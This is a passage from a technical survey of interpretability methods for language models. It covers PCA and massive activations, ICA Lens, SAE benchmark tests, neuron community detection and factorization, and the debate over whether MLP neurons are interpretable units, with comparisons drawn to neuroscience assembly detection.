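Variance depends on squared distances, so a few extreme tokens can determine how PCA ranks directions. Suppose the ordinary variation in a layer has a total variance of 1, and 1% of the tokens lie 50 units away from the others in one direction. These tokens add 0.01 × 0.99 × 50², or about 25, to the variance in that direction, which then accounts for roughly 96% of the total. The first principal component (PC1) therefore mostly separates the extreme tokens from the rest.

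Delisle and Tan (2026) found in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that the first principal component accounts for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of the models they studied, and about 97% in GPT-2. Russo and Durstewitz had described a milder version of this imbalance in spike trains, where PCA tends to put most of the variation on the first component and can therefore produce assemblies of very unequal size.

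SAEs have a related problem, because their reconstruction error also depends on squared distances. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance, but PC1 alone held 99.89%, and the SAEs missed a third of the remaining 0.11%. That 0.11% presumably contains most of what distinguishes one ordinary token from another.

They compared how well SAEs and PCA explain the variance outside PC1, using 64 active latents or 64 components per token. One version of PCA used PC2 to PC65 for every token. The other used the 64 components with the largest values on each token. The table gives the share of the variance outside PC1 that each method left unexplained.

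| Model | PCA, same 64 components | PCA, 64 chosen per token | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 54% | 36% | 14% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 66% | 53% | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69% | 59% | 25% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 59% | 47% | 32% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 52% | 43% | 21% |

PCA gives the smallest possible error for a fixed set of 64 directions, at least on the data used to fit it. Errors of 50% to 70% therefore mean the activity is spread over many dimensions, even without PC1.

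The SAE's advantage over the more flexible version of PCA is harder to interpret because the SAE has four times as many directions available, although both use 64 numbers per token. The tests with planted features showed that having more directions available can improve the fit even when the directions are wrong.

Massive activations have two fairly simple remedies. The first is to remove PC1 before training the SAE and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards. When Delisle and Tan did this, the error outside PC1 fell by 34% in Qwen-2.5-7B, but by less than 5% in the other models. Removing PC1 helps partly because an ordinary SAE uses nearly all of its 64 active latents to rebuild PC1 on the extreme tokens. The second remedy is to divide each activation by its length. In a public SAE for GPT-2, the share of variance left unexplained was 10.9 times as large outside PC1 as overall. When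 Delisle and Tan measured the same SAE on normalized activations, the two shares were almost equal.

The z-scoring used for spike trains would not be enough. It stops a coordinate from dominating because of its size, but massive activations also make coordinates correlated. Suppose five coordinates each have a variance of 1, apart from a jump of 100 that they all make on the same 1% of tokens. After z-scoring, any two of them have a correlation of about 0.99, which gives an eigenvalue of 1 + 4 × 0.99, or about 5. The assembly procedure would report these coordinates as a very strong assembly. They are active together, but the assembly would indicate little except which tokens are extreme.

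### Getting ICA to converge

Whitening gives every direction the same variance, so PC1's size gives it no advantage in ICA. But Liu and Han found that the standard FastICA algorithm often fails on language models, and they suspect extreme activations are part of the cause. Their method, ICA Lens, published in June 2026, is a modified FastICA that runs on graphics processors. They applied it to three small models (GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base), using a million residual-stream activations from each layer. By comparison, each SAE in Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection for Gemma 2, was trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens.

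FastICA adjusts its components repeatedly and normally stops when none of them changes direction by more than a tiny amount between rounds. With a million activations per layer, only 2 of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers met this criterion before the search ran out of time.

Liu and Han made two main changes. They divided every activation by its length (row normalization), so that a token whose activation is 50 times as long as the others no longer has more influence. This alone raised the number of accepted layers to 8. They also relaxed the stopping rule to accept a layer once 95% of its components have settled. The relaxed rule alone gave 6 accepted layers, and the two changes together gave 10. Under this rule, up to 38 of the 768 components in an accepted GPT-2 Small layer may not have settled. Liu and Han kept these components but marked them as unstable. If a layer still failed, they halved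 the number of components and tried again.

Normalization did not always change the number of accepted layers. With 100,000 activations per layer, the strict rule accepted 7 layers and the relaxed rule 9, whether or not Liu and Han normalized the rows.

Convergence is also weak evidence that the components are correct, because it only means that the search has settled on an answer. Nine layers passed the strict test with only 1,000 normalized activations, one more than with a million, even though 1,000 points can hardly determine 768 directions reliably.

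### Can people interpret the components?

Because convergence is such weak evidence, Liu and Han had people inspect the components. They picked 50 converged components at random from each model, and an expert labelled whichever end of each component, positive or negative, had the strongest activation. The expert read the text around strong activations, proposed a label and then wrote sentences to test it.

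A component in GPT-2's first layer, labelled "after", had a value of −22.4 on that word in "I went outside to play after I finished my homework". Replacing "after" with "when" changed the value to −1.0. The sign is arbitrary in ICA, so a large negative value counts as a strong activation. A component in a later layer, labelled "gaming language", had a value of 16.4 on the word "by" in a sentence about healers and a tank in a video game, and −0.3 on the same word in a matching sentence about a manager and an overworked team.

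The experts were highly confident in their labels for 127 of the 150 components. They had medium confidence in 8 labels and low confidence in 7, and found no reliable label for the remaining 8. Just over a third of the components responded mainly to particular words. Others responded to phrases, single letters, sentence structure, topics or repeated text. A second expert tested the 127 high-confidence labels with new sentences and judged that the evidence fully supported 121 of them and partly supported the other 6.

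This result is much better than expected from the 2023 comparison, but nobody labelled random directions, principal components or SAE latents under the same protocol as a control, so it is unclear how much of the success is due to ICA. The second expert also knew the first expert's label, which probably made agreement more likely. Because the labels rely mainly on strong activations, they may not explain the weaker ones.

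Liu and Han also measured how much preceding text each component needs. They cut the text to the last token, the last two tokens and so on, up to 11, and looked for the shortest piece on which the component was still among the 15 strongest, with the same sign. In early layers, the token itself was usually enough. Later layers had more components that needed context, although those that needed the longest context were often most common in the middle layers.

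Components with higher excess kurtosis tended to need less context, with rank correlations between −0.41 and −0.50 in the three models. Non-Gaussianity may therefore be a better guide to features of single words than to features of whole passages. This could also help explain the weak correlation, about 0.15, that Cunningham and colleagues found in 2023 between a direction's kurtosis and its interpretability score, because a feature that depends on a single word is easy to describe.

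Some meanings were spread over several components. Liu and Han gave GPT-2 a paragraph in which "bank" appeared four times, twice meaning a financial institution and twice meaning a riverbank. They found no single component for either meaning. On the first riverbank, the strongest components had labels such as "water", "place" and "body movement". On the second, several had financial labels, even though the text went on to describe a bank of earth. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, and the passage just before this one described a bank with counters, accounts and vaults.

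A neuroscientist might call this a distributed representation of the meaning of "bank", but it could also be a limitation of ICA. With at most 768 components, ICA can't give every sense of every word its own direction, so it would have to represent many senses as combinations of components even if the model had a separate direction for each.

### Sparse probing

Human labels don't show whether a component contains useful information, so Liu and Han also used two tests from SAEBench. One of them, sparse probing, measures whether a few features are enough to recognize a concept. For example, to test whether features can identify news articles about world affairs, it runs the model on labelled articles and averages each feature's activation over each article. It then picks the *k* features whose averages differ most between articles about world affairs and other articles, trains a simple classifier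 on those features and measures its accuracy on new articles. High accuracy with a small *k* means the method has concentrated the concept in a few features.

Each end of an ICA component counts as a separate feature in the test, so GPT-2's 768 components become 1,536 features. Averaged over eight datasets and two layers of each model, ICA was competitive with public SAEs and consistently better than PCA. In one layer of Gemma 2 2B, ICA also did better than Matryoshka SAEs restricted to small dictionaries.

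PCA and ICA components contain the same information when both methods use the same input and keep all its dimensions. ICA's advantage would then come from choosing better directions in the same space, as it did with the two overlapping assemblies of simulated neurons. In real language models too, non-Gaussianity seems to be a better guide to features than variance.

Small differences in SAEBench scores may not be reliable. Chanin ran the benchmark's tests five times on the same SAE for Gemma 2 2B. Sparse probing scores varied enough that a difference between two single runs could easily be noise if it was less than 0.035 with one latent, or about 0.012 with five. Chanin also compared four similar Matryoshka SAEs and found almost no agreement between tests about which was best, although the tests broadly agreed about SAEs that differed more. ICA's lead over PCA is therefore more convincing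 than any ranking of ICA against SAEs with similar scores.

The most reliable test in Chanin's audit was a version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five. It is based on *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), which compared classifiers trained on SAE latents with plain logistic regression. According to Chanin, the SAE classifiers did worse, even in conditions where good features might have helped, such as when there were few labelled examples, some labels were wrong, or the test data differed from the training data.

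Matching SAEs is therefore a fairly modest achievement. Someone who already has labelled examples of a concept should probably train a classifier directly on the model's activations. ICA is unlikely to change this, because its components are only weighted sums of those activations, which a linear classifier can learn directly. The stronger argument for ICA and SAEs is that they might find features nobody has thought to label. Sparse probing can't test that because it requires labelled concepts.

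### Targeted probe perturbation

The other test, targeted probe perturbation, measures whether a few features can be removed without affecting unrelated concepts. It trains a classifier for each of a set of classes, such as news topics. For one target class, it sets the *N* most relevant features to zero, rebuilds the activations and runs all the classifiers again. The score is the drop in accuracy for the target classifier minus the drop for the others. If accuracy falls by 20 percentage points for the target and by 5 for the others, the score is 0.15.

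ICA scored higher than public SAEs in all three models when *N* was small or medium. With larger *N*, the SAEs matched it and sometimes scored higher. Liu and Han attribute this to dictionary size. Removing 500 features takes away about a third of ICA's 1,536 features in GPT-2, but less than 2% of an SAE with 30,000 latents, so it's much harder to avoid damaging other classes with ICA.

This result deserves the least weight of those in ICA's favour. In Chanin's repeated runs on a single SAE, the score with 50 latents removed averaged 0.094, with a standard deviation of 0.021. At least when 50 or more latents were removed, the score also tended to fall as SAEs trained for longer, which would imply that training makes SAEs worse.

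On artificial data with known features, when the test removed ten latents, the score had essentially no correlation (−0.03) with how well SAEs had recovered the feature directions. The correlation was 0.46 with 100 latents and 0.60 with 500. So ICA's advantage is largest where the score seems least informative. Chanin recommends not using the test at all. Liu and Han cite this criticism and say they don't rely on the test alone.

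### Do ICA and SAEs find the same directions?

For each ICA component, Liu and Han looked for the public SAE latent with the most similar direction in the same layer. The similarity was usually moderate. For the 50 components they had labelled in GPT-2, the cosine similarity ranged from 0.10 to 0.75 and was typically 0.44. The figures for the other two models were nearly the same.

A rough calculation suggests that a random direction in GPT-2's 768 dimensions would have a similarity of about 0.15 with the closest of 30,000 random directions. The typical component's similarity is well above this, so the two methods find related structure, but the least similar components have no real counterpart in the SAE.

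A component and its closest latent can behave similarly even when their similarity is only moderate. The component for "after" had a similarity of 0.44 with its closest latent, which was also the most active latent on the token where the component was strongest. But in each of the three models, the labelled component least similar to its closest latent was strongest on a token where that latent was inactive.

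An ICA component with no matching SAE latent could be a feature the SAE missed or an ICA error. ICA and SAEs agree only about as well as the SAE for the sparse language model in the previous section agreed with the true vectors, so it isn't clear which method is wrong when they disagree.

SAE latents and ICA components also differ in when they are active. In the example Liu and Han plotted, most SAE latents were active on one token or a short run of tokens, while ICA components changed more gradually. One financial ICA component stayed active around "bank", "deposit", "check", "withdraw" and "cash" in the same sentence. Part of this difference arises because an SAE sets most of its latents to exactly zero on each token and ICA doesn't.

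Comparing ICA components with SAE latents can help correct their labels. On Neuronpedia, a public website for SAE features, one Gemma latent had a label about positive affirmations and encouragement. It closely matched an ICA component that Liu and Han's annotators had labelled as female-centred narrative. The latent's activation was 99.5 on a sentence about a woman passionate about books, travel and beauty, 77 on the same sentence about a man, and about 41 on a sentence about a man passionate about cars and football. The ICA label seems closer to what the latent represents, although neither label fully explains these activations.

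### How close is this to assembly detection?

ICA Lens uses the same core algorithm as the standard procedure for finding neuron assemblies, but most of the other steps differ. It analyses residual-stream coordinates instead of neurons. Because it whitens the data and normally keeps every dimension, rotating the residual stream beforehand would not change the components it looks for. This is good when the coordinates are arbitrary, but it also means that a component is not a group of units in any useful sense.

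ICA Lens locates features as directions and finds the tokens on which they are active. It has no cutoff for deciding which units belong to a component, so it doesn't produce a list of units for each one. It also doesn't use the Marčenko-Pastur bound to decide how many components to keep. It has 768 components for a layer of GPT-2, one for each dimension, and this number is not an estimate of how many features the layer has.

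Other researchers have borrowed ICA from brain imaging instead of from spike-train analysis. *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) treats a language model's activations like an fMRI recording and uses ICA to find "functional networks", by analogy with brain regions that are active together. The paper's "neurons" are the outputs of MLP layers, not MLP neurons in the sense used here. *FNF* (2026) uses similar networks as a fingerprint to judge whether two models belong to the same family. This requires the networks to be consistent within a family, but not to correspond to features.

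Two SAE studies come closer to the original procedure. Cunningham and colleagues also ran ICA on about a million activations from MLP layers, as a baseline for their SAEs. Many of the SAE latents in these layers never became active. In some cases, fewer than half the latents in a dictionary twice as large as the MLP layer were active enough to score. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) uses PCA and ICA on MLP activations as baselines for SAE features, but it keeps a chosen number of principal components instead of testing how many are significant.

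A literature search found no study that applies the full procedure, with z-scoring, the Marčenko-Pastur bound, ICA and a membership cutoff, to the MLP neurons of a transformer. The procedure would be easy to try, but the bound would probably not help much. A layer of GPT-2 Small has 3,072 MLP neurons, so with a million tokens the bound is (1 + √(3,072/1,000,000))², or about 1.11. Twenty neurons with pairwise correlations of only 0.007 would produce an eigenvalue above it. Topic, grammar and position in the text can easily produce correlations that small, so many components would probably count as significant whether or not they are features.

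## Grouping transformer neurons that act together

PCA and ICA return directions to which every unit contributes a little. Neuroscientists want assembly detection to give them a short list of neurons that belong together, and a few newer methods come closer to that. Most of these methods look for neurons that influence the model's output together, rather than neurons that are active together. That influence is easy to estimate in a transformer but very hard to measure in a brain.

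The idea dates back to at least 2022. *Progress Report 2*, a blog post from that spring, describes an attempt to trace which MLP neurons in GPT2-xl, the largest version of GPT-2, matter for recalling each of about 1,200 facts. The next post in the series linked neurons that mattered for the same tokens and divided the resulting graph with the Louvain algorithm, a community detection method that splits a graph into groups whose members have stronger links to one another than to the rest. Nobody else had checked the tracing code at that point, so the posts are better evidence that the idea was tried than that it works.

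### Linking neurons by shared influence

Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, took a similar approach with far more data. They ran Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 MLP layers, on ten million prompts, mostly educational web pages, Wikipedia articles and mathematical text. For each prompt, they looked only at the last token and gave every neuron the score

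*a* = |*h* · ∂ log *p* / ∂*h*|

Here *h* is the neuron's activation and *p* is the probability the model assigns to its top prediction for the next token. The derivative measures how fast log *p* changes as *h* rises, so the product estimates how much log *p* would change if *h* were set to zero. A neuron with an activation of 2 and a derivative of 0.15 scores 0.3, so removing it should multiply or divide *p* by about 1.35.

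Shilov and colleagues checked this estimate against 28 neurons in layer 18 that other researchers had already linked to addition. On addition prompts, the 40 highest-scoring neurons in that layer included 17 of the 28. Forty randomly chosen neurons from the layer would include fewer than 0.1 of them on average.

For each prompt, they then kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each of the first 30 layers, 150 in total, and counted how often each pair of neurons made the list together. This is a bit like the frequent item set mining described earlier, because a neuron either counts on a prompt or doesn't, but this step counts only pairs and leaves larger groups for later. The link between two neurons is a z-score, which compares the number of prompts they share with the number their separate frequencies predict. A pair needs a z-score of at least 8 and at least five shared prompts.

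With ten million prompts, even a very weak correlation passes that threshold. In the usual formula, the z-score is the correlation between the two neurons' appearances multiplied by the square root of the number of prompts. The square root of ten million is about 3,160, so a z-score of 8 corresponds to a correlation of 0.0025. Two neurons that each make the list on 10% of prompts would pass if they shared about 102,300 prompts, compared with the 100,000 expected by chance.

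Most of the selection therefore happens in the grouping step. The Leiden algorithm, a successor to Louvain, moves neurons between groups to make the following total as large as possible:

Σ over groups of (sum of z-scores inside the group − γ × number of pairs inside the group)

A group adds to the total only if the average z-score of its pairs is above γ, counting missing links as zero. Shilov and colleagues ran the algorithm with six values of γ from 32 to 1,024, which correspond to average correlations of roughly 0.01 to 0.32, and pooled all the groups of up to 128 neurons. They set aside 17 "always on" neurons that appeared on the list for more than 20% of prompts.

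The neurons in a group are often in different layers. They all act on the same token, but a neuron in layer 2 acts before one in layer 14, so a group can contain successive steps of a computation as well as neurons that work in parallel. In that respect, a group is closer to the fixed sequences that Russo and Durstewitz looked for than to neurons that fire in the same time bin.

### Testing the groups on new prompts

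Community detection will return groups from almost any graph, so Shilov and colleagues tested their groups on another ten million prompts. In each test, they set some neurons to zero at the last token and measured how much the model's prediction changed, using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the old and new probabilities. A divergence of 0 means no change. If the model was certain of the next token, a divergence of 0.2 means that the token's probability fell to 82%, and 0.7 means it fell to 50%.

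For a given prompt and a given set of layers, a group has to pass three tests:

- Removing the group's neurons from those layers gives a divergence of at least 0.7, so the group is necessary.
- Removing all the MLP neurons in those layers except the always-on ones also gives at least 0.7, so the layers matter for this prompt.
- Removing all the MLP neurons in those layers except the group and the always-on ones gives at most 0.2, so the group is sufficient.

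Without the second test, any group would look sufficient in layers that contribute nothing to the prediction.

On 10.3% of the new prompts, at least one group passed all three tests in at least one layer. Calling these prompts "explained" is generous, because the attention layers and the remaining MLP layers work as usual throughout. The groups also have many chances to pass. For example, a group that spans nine layers has 45 runs of consecutive layers in its list, and it only needs to pass on one.

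A baseline is therefore essential. Shilov and colleagues shuffled neurons between groups within each layer, keeping each group's size and the layers it spans. In a smaller experiment with a million prompts, the shuffled groups explained about 3% of prompts, while the real groups explained 9.9%. The shuffled figure is probably well above zero because a single powerful neuron can be enough for a group to pass in one layer, and shuffling doesn't change what that neuron does.

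Results for several layers at once are therefore stronger evidence of real groups. In the main experiment, a single group explained at least four layers on 8.7% of prompts and at least twelve on 3.3%. Large groups don't account for most of this, since coverage was still 6.7% for one layer and 2.5% for eight when groups were limited to 16 neurons.

Many of the groups do simple things. Shilov and colleagues had a language model classify 5,281 of them, and 42% completed common phrases such as "each other". Another 20% mostly suppressed a particular word, such as "fraction", that the model being studied would otherwise overuse. Only 3% of the groups handled grammar, but they accounted for 15% of the prompts that the classified groups explained. Some groups do more complicated things. Removing 42 neurons changed the model's completion of "799 = 17 x" from the correct 47 to 43, and removing seven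 others stopped it from copying a filename from earlier in the prompt.

### Six neurons for "an"

The group that Shilov and colleagues studied most closely promotes words starting with a vowel when the previous word is "an". Its six neurons are in six different layers between layer 2 and layer 14. On 8,000 random prompts ending in "an", removing the six gave a median divergence of 4.99, while removing six random neurons usually changed very little. For the prompt "Diagnostic services play an", removing the group changed the model's top prediction from "essential" to "crucial".

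Keeping only the six and the four always-on neurons, out of the 86,016 in these layers, did little damage, with a median divergence of 0.053. Oddly, removing all the neurons except the always-on ones did less damage (3.15) than removing just the six. One possible explanation is that other neurons in these layers promote words that fit the meaning, whatever letter they start with, and the six normally suppress those neurons.

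The six neurons were largely interchangeable. Shilov and colleagues tried all 64 combinations of them on 100 prompts where the group had passed the tests, again with the other MLP neurons in those layers removed.

| Neurons kept | Mean divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| Layer 14 and layer 5 neurons only | 0.07 |
| Layer 12 and layer 5 neurons only | about 0.2 |
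| Layer 14 neuron only | 0.68 |
| None | 4.56 |

The layer 14 neuron can produce most of the group's effect alone, but removing it has little effect when the other five are present. Shilov and colleagues call this redundant voting. A researcher who removed one neuron at a time would have concluded that none of the six mattered. Other groups are much more fragile. In the group that copies filenames and other names, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

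### Shared influence or shared activity?

Neuroscientists mostly have to link neurons by correlated activity instead of influence. Shilov and colleagues compared the two approaches by using eight different scores to choose the top five neurons in each layer, leaving the rest of the method unchanged.

| Score for choosing neurons | Prompts explained |
|---|---|
| Activation × gradient (main method) | 9.94% |
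| Standardized activation × gradient | 9.04% |
| Activation × gradient for the word that really came next | 8.88% |
| Activation × gradient for the gap between the top two predictions | 8.74% |
| Gradient alone | 6.31% |
| Activation × length of the neuron's output vector | 2.74% |
| Activation alone | 2.72% |
| Standardized activation alone | 2.53% |
| Shuffled groups | 2.91% |

All five scores that used a gradient did far better than the three that didn't, so influence clearly matters for finding groups that control the next token. Standardizing the activations, which is close to the z-scoring in the assembly procedure, did not help.

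The table suggests that a layer's most active neurons are usually not its most influential ones, but activity could still contain useful information about groups. The shuffled groups contain neurons that the main method had already selected for their influence, so they are a demanding baseline for methods that never used a gradient. The tests also favor groups that influence the next token. A group that tracks whether the passage is in French could be a good assembly and still fail on most prompts, because most single predictions wouldn't depend on it. Finally, all of the activity scores kept only the five strongest neurons in each layer, which discards nearly all of the correlations that PCA and ICA use.

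### Factorizing MLP activations

Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, found groups with effects on the output from activity alone. They put the activations of one MLP layer in a table *A*, with a row for each neuron and a column for each token, and looked for two smaller tables such that

*A* ≈ *ZY*

Each column of *Z* is a feature, with one weight per neuron. Each row of *Y* gives the strength of one feature on each token. The values in *Y* can't be negative, but the weights in *Z* can, because MLP neurons sometimes have negative activations. The method is therefore called semi-nonnegative matrix factorization (SNMF). Jonas and Kording used the fully nonnegative version on the microprocessor.

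The algorithm starts with random values and updates *Z* and *Y* in turn to reduce the squared error. In each column of *Z*, it keeps a fixed percentage of the weights, choosing the largest, and sets the rest to zero. This turns each feature into a list of neurons, and a neuron can be on several lists.

Sparsity also narrows down the possible answers. In the earlier example of two groups, *a* and *b*, with five neurons each and two in common, the columns of *Z* could be *a* and *b*. But *a* − 0.1*b* and *b* − 0.1*a* would fit the data equally well, because nonnegative amounts of these two columns can produce any mixture of the groups. A rule that keeps only five weights per column excludes this second pair, since both columns have weights on all eight neurons.

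Shafran and colleagues extracted 100 to 400 features from single layers of GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They had GPT-4o-mini describe each feature, then generated five sentences that fitted the description and five neutral ones. More than 75% of the features matched the fitting sentences better than the neutral ones. This test is fairly easy, since a feature with a meaningless description would pass about half the time. The features did about as well as those from public SAEs for MLP outputs, and better than those from SAEs of the same size trained on the same data.

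Steering gave a clearer result. Shafran and colleagues amplified one feature at a time while the model continued the words "I think that", and GPT-4o-mini rated how well the text expressed the feature's description and how fluent it was. On 50 examples, these ratings agreed well with people's (a rank correlation of 0.8). SNMF did better than the SAEs in every layer they tested, and it often matched or beat directions calculated from labelled examples, even though it uses no labels. They scored each feature at its best setting out of 14, which inflates the results for all of the methods. Steering also shows only that these neurons can produce the effect when amplified together, not that the model normally relies on them for it.

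Shafran and colleagues always used fewer than 500 features in layers with thousands of neurons, so SNMF has not yet been tested where features outnumber neurons. They also left PCA and ICA out of their comparison because earlier work, including a comparison by Cunningham and colleagues, had ranked both below SAEs. That earlier comparison put ICA at a disadvantage, so it remains unclear how SNMF compares with the standard assembly procedure.

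The features for the seven days of the week share a core of neurons, and each day also has some neurons of its own. In GPT-2 Large, amplifying the core raised the scores of all seven day names by 4.7 to 6.0 logits (one extra logit multiplies a token's odds by about 2.7). Amplifying Friday's own neurons raised "Friday" by 1.3 logits and lowered the other six days by 1.6 to 2.9. The separation isn't perfect. For example, amplifying Saturday's own neurons also raised "Sunday" slightly.

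### Groups within a single task

Other researchers start with a task and group only the neurons that matter for it. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest circuit, or set of units, that preserves Llama-3.1-8B's choice between singular and plural verbs when every other unit is held at its average value. About 200 MLP neurons were enough to reproduce the choice almost perfectly, which is close to the number of SAE latents needed.

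Earlier comparisons had made neurons look much worse than SAEs. Arora and colleagues attribute this partly to the comparisons using the coordinates of an MLP layer's output, which belong to the residual stream. Those coordinates are arbitrary, as described at the start, and circuits made from them were about 100 times larger than circuits of MLP neurons. A better method for estimating each unit's influence closed the rest of the gap.

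For the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", the method selected 257 neurons. Arora and colleagues picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them by hand into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". For five of the six groups, changing the group's strength changed the model's top answer. When they suppressed the two "Texas" neurons, the model answered with the capital of a different state. The full set of 257 is probably less tidy than the six groups suggest, because the neurons in those groups were picked by hand.

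To replace the hand sorting, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, describe each neuron by two lists of numbers. One measures how much each input token contributed to the neuron's activation, and the other how much the neuron contributed to each possible output. The similarity of two neurons on a prompt is the harmonic mean of their input similarity *s* and output similarity *t*:

2*st* / (*s* + *t*)

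Two neurons with an input similarity of 0.9 and an output similarity of 0.1 score only 0.18. Negative similarities count as zero, so neurons that respond to the same words but push the answer in opposite directions score zero. On questions about state capitals, this scoring almost eliminated groups with directly opposed members. With 16 groups, ordinary *k*-means clustering of the same lists put directly opposed neurons together 14% of the time.

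Arora and colleagues then average the scores over prompts and split the neurons with spectral clustering, another form of community detection. They choose the number of groups by hand, so ADAG doesn't determine how many there are. The groups aren't very distinct. Their silhouette score was 0.07 with 16 groups and 0.19 with 64, on a scale from −1 to 1 where a high score means that members are much more similar to one another than to the nearest other group. Still, language models' descriptions of the groups predicted the neurons' effects on the output better than human descriptions did, with an average correlation of 0.81 against 0.65.

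### When neurons have several functions

Both the Leiden algorithm and spectral clustering put every neuron in exactly one group. This is a problem for the weekday features, for example, because their core neurons would belong in seven groups at once.

The earlier eight-neuron example of overlapping assemblies makes the consequences easy to work out. Suppose that the two functions are rare and equally common, that they never occur on the same prompt, and that all five neurons make the list whenever their function is in use. Neurons with only one function then have a correlation of about 1 with others of the same function and 0.71 with the two shared neurons. If the links are these correlations, the best division depends on γ:

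| γ | Best groups |
|---|---|
| Below 0.28 | One group of eight |
| 0.28 to 0.71 | A group of five and a group of three |
| 0.71 to 1 | Groups of three, two and three |

No value of γ gives two groups of five. In the middle range, one function keeps all its neurons and the other loses two of its five, so its group might well fail the sufficiency test. Pooling the results from several values, as Shilov and colleagues do, adds candidates but recovers both groups only if the algorithm happens to assign the shared neurons differently in different runs. They acknowledge this limitation and suggest a version with overlapping groups.

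Pooling the six values of γ explained 10.3% of prompts, compared with 5.7% for the best single value. Adding eight more values raised this only to 10.4%, so trying more resolutions won't explain many more prompts. Other groups could still exist, because every run has the same restriction and could miss them.

Shilov and colleagues say their method could also miss a group if the mechanism is too rare in the ten million prompts or uses neurons at several token positions. In "2+5=", for example, some neurons might process the numbers at earlier positions, which the method does not cover.

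### Are neurons the right units?

All of these methods assume that single neurons are sensible units to group. The main reason to doubt this is superposition, which makes it hard to identify any one feature from a list of neurons. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* mentions an earlier study of a small language model in which each neuron responded to an average of 3.6 recognizable patterns.

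*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that researchers have misread much of this evidence. Cammarata had helped to find the original example of superposition, an image network that seemed to spread a car feature over several dog neurons. The essay argues that nothing later in that network uses the combination. It attributes most apparent polysemanticity to neurons gradually coming to detect more things. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and later also "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

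In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, a language model from Alibaba, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron) have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs. Cammarata acknowledges that these figures depend on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one job. For example, someone could reasonably count "iy" and "do it yourself" as two jobs.

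In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) made more systematic measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its MLP layers consists of many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the selected experts' activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Neuron descriptions written by AI agents were good enough to distinguish passages that strongly activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The researchers still found some neurons to be genuinely polysemantic.

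Both works come from Goodfire, where most of Shilov and colleagues also work. But *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme, reached similar conclusions. Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what activates them. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B promotes "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for the password-cracking program John the Ripper. It looks polysemantic if judged by its inputs, but its effect is the same each time.

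The strongest reply so far concerns scale. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in loss within 2.9%. In Gemma 3, the share of neurons needed fell from 38% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The largest model therefore needs roughly 4,600 neurons per layer, which helps explain why groups of up to 128 neurons explain only a tenth of prompts.

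inneratom-ai also found that routing can make neurons look cleaner than they are. An expert sees only the tokens that the router sends to it, so its neurons can look selective simply because those tokens are alike. In two mixture-of-experts models, sorting the tokens with ordinary clustering made the neurons look almost as selective. The post does not include this check for the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, and notes that routing there depends much less on which token it is.

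Evidence from older image networks is less relevant. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that principal components explain AlexNet, an image network from 2012, more fully and clearly than its neurons. This fits Cammarata's finding that changes to a network's architecture made its neurons much easier to interpret.

Even if nearly every MLP neuron has a single function, superposition could still be common in the residual stream. Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 MLP neurons, and each adds its own fixed direction to a residual stream with only 4,096 dimensions. That is 112 directions per dimension, so they have to overlap. Much of the recent evidence for neurons is therefore compatible with the case for SAEs on the residual stream. It counts more directly against the assumption that MLP neurons are too tangled to study, which now looks too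 pessimistic.

How far this extends to unusual text is uncertain. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, points out that one of the original reasons for studying networks from the inside was to explain and anticipate harmful behaviour in unexpected situations. Shilov and colleagues found that their groups depend on the text used to build the graph, which was mostly encyclopedic, educational and mathematical. But in a first practical test, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose neurons by their descriptions and effects and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

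## What chance and untrained networks produce

Any method for finding assemblies or features will return some even from data that contain none. Researchers therefore need to compare its results with what it finds in a null model, a version of the data or network without the structure they are looking for. Interpretability researchers have fewer null models than neuroscientists have for spike trains. Their early results are concerning because SAEs find features that look meaningful even in untrained transformers.

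### Co-activity without assemblies

Neurons can fire together without forming a meaningful assembly. In the earlier example of 32 neurons and 8,000 bins of 20 milliseconds, suppose the animal is alert for half of the recording and drowsy for the rest. Each neuron fires 30 spikes per second when the animal is alert and 10 when it is drowsy, and the neurons are otherwise independent. Any two of them then have a correlation of about 0.09, which gives an eigenvalue of 1 + 31 × 0.09, or about 3.8. This exceeds the Marčenko-Pastur bound of 1.13, so the standard procedure would report an assembly containing every neuron. Someone studying slow joint changes in firing rate might accept that result, but it would mislead someone looking for coordination within a few dozen milliseconds.

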